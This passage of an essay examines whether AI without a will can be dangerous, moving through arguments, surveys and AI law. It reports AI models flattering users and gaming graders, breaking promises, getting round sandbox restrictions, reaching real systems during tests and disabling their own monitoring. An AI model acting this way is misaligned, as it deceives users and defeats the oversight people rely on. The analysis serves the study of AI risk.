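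Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that they will, but thinks it may not predict much. Without knowing an agent's goals, we often can't say which of its options would give it more power. For example, a boat is more useful than a lorry to an agent that wants to cross a lake, but less useful to one that wants to cross a desert. Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. If so, the argument that AI will seek power is strongest for the systems that people fear most.

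*The Veto Variable* (2026) discusses Gallow's objection that agents with randomly selected desires would have only a bias towards such behaviour. The paper replies that an early shutdown makes success less likely for any goal that takes time to achieve, but concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction". For example, if the coffee robot has a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off, it still has an incentive to disable the person, but a penalty of two millionths of a point for doing so would outweigh that incentive.

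These objections weaken the case for expecting a catastrophe, but they don't support Samuel's or Andreessen's argument. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he values other things more than money. A machine with no values beyond its assigned task would lack that restraint unless somebody added it. His argument therefore gives a reason to trust a machine only when it has many values.

Thorstad also borrows an example from Russell, in which a superintelligence gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would do this. It said no and gave moral reasons. The answer supports Pinker's view that a capable system would understand what people mean, although the model was only answering a hypothetical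 question, not running a real laboratory. The answer is also reassuring because the model put moral limits on how it would pursue its sole aim, whereas the danger in Russell's example comes from a machine that obeys perfectly.

LeCun and Bengio both now discuss safety as something engineers have to build. According to The Decoder, LeCun thinks language models currently pose no existential threat because they can't truly plan, and that danger arises only if systems become autonomous. For smarter systems, he proposes hard-coded goals and guardrails. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, attributes to him the statement that such systems should be able to "do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss AI that does research better than scientists do, and LeCun predicts that "we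 will still be their boss".

*AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (Bengio, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals, and could act as a guardrail for AI agents that do. Nobody would need to invent such a system if all AI lacked goals by nature, as Andreessen thinks. LeCun's design would still depend on people choosing the right goals and guardrails, the problem Wiener raised in 1960.

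### How many people give this reason for dismissing the risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey that asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed and why. About 31% (342 people) disagreed, and the researchers sorted their explanations into themes. The table gives the most relevant themes, with shares of the whole sample calculated from the published percentages.

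| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 who disagreed | Approximate number of people | Share of all 1,101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 | 11.2% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 | 7.3% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 | 6.7% |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | 30 | 2.7% |
| AI isn't sentient, intelligent or autonomous enough | 5.0% | 17 | 1.5% |
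| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | 0.9% |

Two of these themes resemble the argument that a machine without a will can't be dangerous. One person who expected AI to stay under control wrote that it "will only do as programed". Another, who thought AI couldn't cause harm, doubted that it would have a reason to take over, since it doesn't feel emotions. Together the two themes account for about 47 people, or 4.3% of the sample. This is an upper limit, because one answer could count towards both themes. Some of the 47 also had other reasons, such as believing that regulation would keep AI under control.

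More than twice as many people said other problems mattered more, often citing climate change. They were partly responding to the wording of the statement, which invites a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. Some of them may think AI is dangerous but less urgent.

The researchers analysed explanations only from people who disagreed with the statement, so the 4.3% leaves out anyone who thinks that machines just follow orders but fears extinction anyway. People also don't always know or mention all their reasons, so the figure is not an estimate of how many people think that AI has no will. In the 2025 survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do. The two surveys used different questions and samples, and the researchers in the Rethink Priorities study did not weight their online volunteers' answers to match the population.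 Still, the gap is so large that many people probably hold this belief without treating it as a reason to dismiss the risk of extinction.

### What AI experts believe

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with statements about AI risk from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Most of the experts were academics, and all had graduate-level training or professional experience in machine learning. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people invited took part, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

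| Statement | Agree | Average, all | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 3.06 | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
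| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The three groups gave similar answers about self-preservation, with safety researchers averaging only 0.36 points more than academics. The two groups were 1.64 points apart on whether people can always turn AI off. So a belief that machines will never try to protect themselves was not the main reason academics were less worried than safety researchers.

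The averages for safety researchers need particular caution because only seven of them seem to have answered this part of the survey. Field's paper gives the group's averages for nine statements, and all nine are multiples of one seventh.

Field found that the experts' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think it would have no goals of its own, people could always turn it off, and catastrophic risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect self-preservation drives and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This is the best evidence that experts connect the absence of goals with safety, but it doesn't show that they infer one from the other. Someone might decide that the risks are exaggerated because past predictions of disaster failed, and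 then be drawn to the idea of AI as a tool.

The experts who knew less about AI safety research were also less worried. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought that future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come first. The relationship is also weak, with a correlation of −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

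The paper's abstract understates how much the experts knew. It says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. In the detailed results, 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The other 37% knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it.

Field also tested whether reading about the subject changed the experts' minds. Each expert read one of four short passages. One was by Russell, on the problem of giving machines the right goals, and another was a news article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage might have made a clearer difference, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

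## How an AI that follows instructions can still be misaligned

An AI can do exactly what people tell it to do and still produce a result that nobody wanted. Wiener warned of this in connection with nuclear war, but it could happen just as easily in a customer support office. It usually takes three steps:

1. Someone has an intention, such as helping customers.
2. They state a proxy for it, something easier to measure that normally goes along with it, such as the number of support tickets closed.
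3. The system finds the behaviour that scores best on the proxy, even if that behaviour does nothing for the intention.

None of these steps requires the system to have a will of its own or to refuse anything. AI companies reported several failures of roughly this kind in 2025 and 2026. In some of them, the system also broke one instruction, often while carrying out another, so these cases are hard to classify as obedient or disobedient.

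### Closing tickets without solving problems

Suppose a company receives 100 support tickets a day and tells an AI system to close as many as possible. The system could work through each problem properly, which would solve and close 60. Or it could send everyone a stock reply and mark the tickets as closed, which would close 95 but solve only 20. A system that does as instructed will therefore send the stock reply, leaving 75 customers a day with a closed ticket and an unsolved problem.

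This is specification gaming. The word "gaming" suggests cunning, but the system needn't know what the manager was hoping for.

The same thing can be put more generally. Call each way of behaving a policy, π. Let P(π) be its score on the proxy and T(π) be how well it serves the real intention. The system picks the policy with the highest P, which we can call π̂, but the company cares about T(π̂). If π* is the policy with the highest T, the cost of relying on the proxy is

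T(π*) − T(π̂)

which in this example is 60 − 20 = 40 solved problems a day.

A proxy does no harm if the policy that scores best on it is also the best by the true measure. The number of tickets closed may have been such a proxy when the company chose it, because human staff rarely closed a ticket without solving the problem. It stops being one once a system can search a wider range of policies and finds one that closes more tickets without solving more problems. A more capable system can therefore serve its owner worse than a weaker one, even though both follow the same instruction.

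The manager might respond by taking off two points for every ticket that a customer reopens. If 30 of the 75 dissatisfied customers reopen theirs, the stock reply scores 95 − 2 × 30 = 35, less than the 60 for honest work. But the system might also learn to make the "reopen" button hard to find. If only 5 customers manage to press it, the stock reply scores 95 − 2 × 5 = 85, with the same 20 problems solved. Patches like this can still be worthwhile, since each one rules out some bad policies. The company can also check a sample of tickets by hand, but it can't assume that the last patch was enough.

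A modern AI system may learn a proxy that nobody stated. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many actions, a grader (usually another piece of software) scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a program for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. In both cases the designers had asked for the right thing, but the system learned something else that was correlated with it in training.

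People use "misalignment" for several kinds of failure in systems that try to follow instructions. The table lists four.

| What the system does | Example | Has it disobeyed? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the wrong objective faithfully | Closing tickets without solving problems | No |
| Pleases the user or the grader | Praising a bad business plan | Usually not |
| Presses on with a task past its intended limits | Publishing results that were meant to stay internal | It breaks one instruction while carrying out another |
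| Serves a harmful user faithfully | Designing a poison on request | Not the user, but possibly the developer |

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, partly to improve its default personality. The company withdrew the update the following week and described it in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* as "overly flattering or agreeable". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the episode explains that a sycophantic model exploits the quirks of the people who judge its answers, so the answers look better without being better.

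OpenAI explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). It wanted a helpful chatbot, but its proxy for helpfulness was how people reacted soon after reading a reply. People can easily like a reply that doesn't help them. Someone who describes a hopeless business plan may well prefer praise to an accurate list of its problems, and only change his mind after spending his savings on the plan.

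OpenAI's own checks missed the problem because they also relied on proxies. In a fuller account, OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI did not require a sycophancy test before release, and it promised to add one.

An OpenAI chatbot was misaligned because it agreed with people too readily, which shows that a misaligned AI need not be rebellious. The fault was also easy to reverse, since OpenAI could return to the previous version as soon as it understood the problem, and the software did nothing to prevent this.

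### Training that favours the grader

A model can also learn to do whatever it predicts the grader that scores it in training will reward. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of computer code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the styles are A and B, and R is the share of programs that a copy writes in style A, the measure is

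R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A)

A positive result means the model's code follows the grader. The researchers compared log-odds rather than the shares themselves, which avoids problems when a share is close to 0 or 100%. They chose styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. They used documents rather than direct statements because a capable model might recognise a direct statement as a test. They also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please each time.

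Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run, which suggests that training specifically increased the grader's influence.

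Another experiment tested the model's honesty by making it choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and completing the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both sets of documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the later version mostly did the reverse of what it had learned its developers wanted. However, it had broken its promise at close to that 87% rate before seeing any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded task completion hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest.

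Whether a reward-seeking model is obedient depends on whose orders count. It breaks promises to the supervisor and disobeys the leadership, but it consistently does what it predicts the grader will reward. We would probably call a person who behaved this way servile rather than rebellious.

The results don't show that OpenAI's released models behave this way, because the versions tested had no safety training and most of the measurements come from coding tasks. The researchers also can't rule out that something about the documents other than the preferences described in them favoured the grader.

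Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely more on the grader, because working out what it rewards is a general strategy that scores well in many different environments. As a simplified example of why this might happen, suppose a model trains on 1,000 exercises. If they are all of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind can be rewarded up to 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each such trick can be rewarded at most 10 times, but working out what the grader scores highly can still be rewarded up to 1,000 times.

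But doing what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't explain why a model would learn to follow the grader instead. The graders' mistakes must matter too. Whenever a grader rewards bad work or penalises good work, a model scores higher by following the grader than by doing what the developers intend.

Reward-seeking also makes safety tests harder to interpret, because a model that aims to satisfy graders should do well on tests that graders score. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly writes that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

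### Carrying on past the limits of a task

Flattery and reward-seeking affect what a model tells people. An agent that works unsupervised for hours can also do things that nobody authorised, because they help it finish the job.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, one of OpenAI's models found a way to improve results in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model had been told to report its results only in Slack, a workplace chat app, but it instead followed the contest's public instructions, which ask people to submit results on GitHub, a code-sharing website. OpenAI had blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions, found one, and posted the material publicly. Earlier models had failed to find a way around the restrictions and given up on that part of the task.

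The model followed the contest organisers' instructions to entrants but broke a direct order from OpenAI. No one has identified anything it gained from this beyond completing one more step of the task.

In a more serious case, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In nine of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models.

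Companies can make models less likely to overstep their limits, at least in the situations they test. OpenAI based an evaluation on its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, to test whether a model does this when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, overstepped its limits in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did so in none.

The following month, OpenAI reported that its agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence. One of the agents ran on GPT-6 Astra, whose perfect score on the earlier evaluation hadn't guaranteed good behaviour in a different situation.

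An AI can follow an instruction in a way that neither "obedient" nor "disobedient" describes well. Suppose an office manager asks an assistant to keep the noise down during a meeting, and the assistant disconnects the fire alarm. Calling him disobedient seems wrong, because disconnecting the alarm was one way of carrying out the instruction. But it would be just as odd to praise his obedience, since no sensible manager would have meant to include the fire alarm.

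Whether he obeyed depends on whether he really understood the request that way or was using it as an excuse. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still trying to answer much the same question about its models, which might have been overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring. These would need different remedies, because clearer instructions should help an overzealous agent, but an agent that tends to evade monitoring might find another excuse.

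### Faithful service to a harmful user

An expert system that designs a poison for a murderer has done what its user wanted. Many people would call this misuse rather than misalignment, because the bad intention is the murderer's.

When an AI obeys a user who asks for help killing people, whether it is misaligned depends on what its developer intended. It is misaligned if the developer trained it to refuse such requests, even though it did what the user wanted. If the developer built it to obey everyone, it is aligned with the intentions of both the developer and the user, but it can still help kill people.

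AI companies have sometimes counted helping with harmful requests as a fault in the model. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for signs of misalignment, including cooperation with misuse, in simulated settings with some safeguards turned off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, particularly in cooperating with harmful requests, although OpenAI's o3 did better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures.

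Separating misuse from the other failures matters in practice. A model that followed its instructions more strictly would probably have posted its contest results in Slack, as OpenAI asked, but it would also be more useful to the poisoner. So developers can't fix both problems simply by making their models more obedient, and they have to decide whose instructions the model should follow and when it should refuse.

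### Are these just engineering faults?

A sceptic could call all this ordinary debugging. Software has always done what its programmers wrote, even when they meant something else, and calling the result "misalignment" makes a badly chosen target or a leaky test environment sound like a flaw in the machine's character.

Some of the evidence supports this view. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, which is an ordinary fault, and that ordinary training to remember them helped keep the models within their limits. OpenAI also built a monitor that reviews the whole task, because a series of steps can break a rule even when each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

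Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. A model that attacks a real computer because its testers said it was fake is arguably just following instructions. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

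Anthropic went further in a letter to Congress, saying that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later retreated from this claim, according to a list of criticisms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

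The misconfiguration can't explain the AISI tests, where internet access was on by design. That was arguably bad design, and AISI has since stopped leaving access on as standard. Open access explains how the model could reach real organisations, but not why it went beyond the scope of the test in nine attempts and not in the other 34. In the speedrun case the restrictions were in place, and the model spent an hour getting round them. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has accepted that its models will try to get out of their sandboxes, the closed environments they are supposed to work in.

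Concealment is also hard to describe as an ordinary bug, because a program with a fault such as a wrong date format doesn't usually try to hide it. METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and 25 of its 44 cases involve both overreach and deception. METR selected cases in which an agent had clearly gone against its user's intention, so the count doesn't measure how common deception is in everyday use.

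Most of these incidents can be described as both engineering faults and misalignment, since a mismatch between intention and behaviour counts as misalignment even when its cause is mundane. The sceptic's better argument is that there is little reason to expect a catastrophe if developers can find and fix these faults faster than they appear. The speedrun incident is some evidence against relying on that. The earlier models had also tried to publish their results, and they stayed within their limits only because they couldn't find a way out.

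### Limited capability as the reason for low risk

In its review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), METR gave a similar reason for thinking that the risk in mid-2026 was low. The report argues that misalignment in Anthropic's models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Some of its supporting claims are about ability, such as that the models probably aren't hiding any strong capabilities. Others are that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

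In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on METR's behalf that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

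In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no publicly available model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities from these tasks alone, because it didn't have enough hard ones.

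By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had judged the risk from misaligned actions by the company's models to be "very low, but not fully negligible".

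Samuel and Andreessen argue that machines are safe because they have no will, which, if true, would keep them safe however capable they became. METR considers current models safe mainly because they aren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage, so each more capable model needs a fresh assessment.

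## Autonomy and disobedience in AI law and policy proposals

If current AI models are safe mainly because of what they can't yet do, someone has to decide which future models need checking. Legislators mostly go by the amount of computing used to train a model, a rough measure of capability. Several laws and bills also mention loss of control, which they usually define by what a system does. Hardly any depend on whether a machine has a will, and the US bill that comes closest to doing so would largely not cover an obedient machine, even a very dangerous one.

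### Who sets the objectives

United States federal law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Read literally, this excludes any machine that chooses its own objectives, so Deutsch's AGI would not count as AI. A court probably wouldn't accept that as a defence, since somebody must have built the machine for some purpose.

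The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, also referred to "human-defined objectives" in its definition of AI until 2023, when it changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives". The European Union's AI Act (2024) and California's SB 53 (2025) use the newer wording, so both could apply to a machine that had developed its own goals.

The AI Act describes AI systems as working with "varying levels of autonomy", which its preamble explains as some independence from human involvement. This is operational autonomy, and the Act can cover a system that has very little of it. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of tasks, but doesn't mention goals or refusal.

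On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition, so the new term applies even to a spam filter in a federal office. A week earlier, Trump had complained that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

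The new name, "Super Intelligence", may get its own definition. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft one for Congress, which made it due on 28 November. Meanwhile, Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", and Giella found federal web pages that use both terms. A reader of a federal report on Super Intelligence can't tell from the name whether it concerns a program that sorts forms or a machine more intelligent than any human.

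### Two systems under eight texts

Two imagined systems help show what each law or bill responds to. The first, the poison designer, took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, does better than people at most cognitive tasks, and works only when asked. It never refuses an order, and its reckless owner has just told it to design a chemical weapon. The second, the job sorter, is a small program that a company uses to screen job applications. It keeps sending rejections after the manager tells it to stop.

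The table includes two laws (the AI Act and SB 53), two sets of voluntary guidance (the EU's code of practice and China's framework) and four bills in the US Congress.

| Text | Poison designer | Job sorter |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Covered by capability: over 10²⁵ operations | Covered by use: hiring counts as high-risk |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Covered by capability: help with weapons | Not covered: too small |
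| California's SB 53 | Covered by capability: over 10²⁶ operations | Not covered: too small |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Covered by capability: over 10²⁶ operations | Not covered, although its behaviour fits the bill's definition of loss of control |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Banned, by capability | Probably not covered |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably covered, as a powerful system | Not covered |
| Sherman bill | Outside its focus: a tool in human hands | Outside its focus: no goals of its own |
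| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Covered by capability: misuse for weapons | Covered only by general advice to keep people in control |

When a text applies to the poison designer, it is nearly always because of the system's capability and never because of its operational autonomy. Most of the texts don't cover the job sorter, although it is the only one of the two that disobeys anyone. That is usually sensible, because a faulty screening program can do only limited damage and ordinary law already gives rejected applicants some protection.

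The EU AI Act regulates uses of AI as well as models. It classes software for screening job applicants as high-risk, and people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This rule applies whether the system fails to stop because of a bug or because it is pursuing its own goals.

Computing thresholds can also miss capable systems. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train would be above the AI Act's threshold but below those in SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. As developers find more efficient methods, a model below all three thresholds could be as dangerous as the poison designer.

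### How SB 53 and the EU code describe loss of control

SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, those trained with the most computing power, to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one of several ways. These include helping an owner make a chemical weapon, which requires no disobedience, and evading the control of the developer or user.

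A third concerns conduct that has no meaningful human oversight and would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Murder normally depends on the killer's intent, but this wording lets the law classify the act without first deciding whether the machine intended anything.

The EU's code of practice tells developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, including loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible sources include deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals. An AI that designs poisons at its owner's direction falls under the weapons risk instead, because its owner can still control it.

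China's framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, comes closer to the popular picture of AI. It warns that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Testers can check whether a program copies itself, but they have no agreed way to check whether it is self-aware. A program that copied itself across thousands of computers would be a problem even if it were not self-aware.

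### "And" in one bill, "or" in the next

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the US Senate in September of that year. Under their bill, artificial superintelligence must have all of these characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
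- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify itself in ways that might plausibly get round human control.

The poison designer has only the middle one, so it isn't a superintelligence under this bill, however capable it is. Its owner might be able to change that by adding software that lets it work unsupervised and rewrite its own code. But the developer's duties don't depend on the label. They depend only on having used more than 10²⁶ operations, and they include giving the Department of Energy's testers access to the model on request. A developer that ignored them would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

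Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, testers would collect data on the likelihood of several kinds of incident, including loss of control. The bill lists seven forms of behaviour, any one of which counts as loss of control. Some involve disobedience, such as behaving contrary to instructions or subverting shutdown. Others can occur without it, such as operating beyond the intended scope or pursuing unintended goals. Wiener's bottle factory arguably pursued an unintended goal while following its program exactly.

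None of the seven describes the poison designer, which does what its operator intends. The bill has a separate category for the risk of weaponisation, but only by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government", and a careless owner with no political motive may not be any of these.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take a simpler approach in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 with a summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in which superintelligence meant AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Autonomy wasn't part of the definition. Written as formulas, the two approaches are:

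Hawley–Blumenthal: superintelligence = capability AND autonomy AND possible escape from control

Sanders–Casar: superintelligence = capability OR the ability to disempower humanity

Adding a condition to a definition with "and" makes it cover fewer systems, while adding one with "or" makes it cover more. The poison-designing system would be legal under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill once its developer had joined the testing programme, but building it would be a crime under the Sanders–Casar bill.

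The word "match" would also have made the summary ban AGI under the name of superintelligence, because a machine that merely equals people across a broad range of tasks is an AGI by most definitions. The text of the bill, which the sponsors released three weeks later, would ban a system that *beats* human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

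### The "precursor" traits

The Sanders–Casar bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system needs only one to be banned. Roll Call mentions a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds hacking into computers and the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

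These are mostly capacities rather than tendencies, so a system that could deceive people but never did would still seem to be illegal. A chatbot that can write convincing dialogue for a con man arguably has that capacity. The poison designer would be illegal on two grounds, because it surpasses people and can help to design a weapon. The job sorter probably wouldn't be illegal, since a bug that makes a program ignore "stop" does little to bring it closer to superintelligence.

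Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both are precursor traits. Reason seems to read the bill correctly. Whether this counts against the bill depends on one's view of today's models, and Sanders and Casar want to pause the most advanced ones anyway. A law that leaves out autonomy and behaviour altogether, as this one does, draws its line at what a system could do, and 2026 models can already do a great deal.

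### When people hand over control

Most of these texts describe loss of control as something that a machine does. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and about 30 countries support, uses the term more broadly, for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The first edition, in January 2025, distinguished active loss of control, where a system undermines people's efforts to direct it, from passive loss of control, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They might stop because they trust the system too much, because its decisions have become too complicated to check, or because competitors who don't check are faster.

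The second edition, in February 2026, said that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for a loss-of-control scenario but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also said that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are.

In the passive version, an AI does not have to resist anything. Suppose a city council lets a system draft its budget, and the drafts are good. After ten years, the officials who used to write budgets have retired, and nobody left can tell whether a cut to the fire service is wise. The council can still vote the budget down, and the system would obediently write another, but the councillors would understand the new one no better.

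Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently urged leaders not to allow a "handover" of society to AI, according to Giella. The word suggests that people would give control to AI, although Wang also finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of machines a thousand times smarter than humans.

The council's budget fits none of the seven forms of loss of control in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because each is a kind of behaviour by an AI system. The EU code's definition fits better, since people could lose the ability to direct a model for reasons that have little to do with the model's behaviour. The AI Act also requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. This is a modest remedy, because someone who is well aware of the tendency may still not have time to check 400 recommendations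 in a morning.

The AI Kill Switch Act would do little for the council either. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu, one of its sponsors. That ability could be very useful against a system that has broken into other people's computers. If a hospital can no longer run without an AI system, that system can still be shut down, but doing so might kill patients.

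### Keeping the capability and dropping the autonomy

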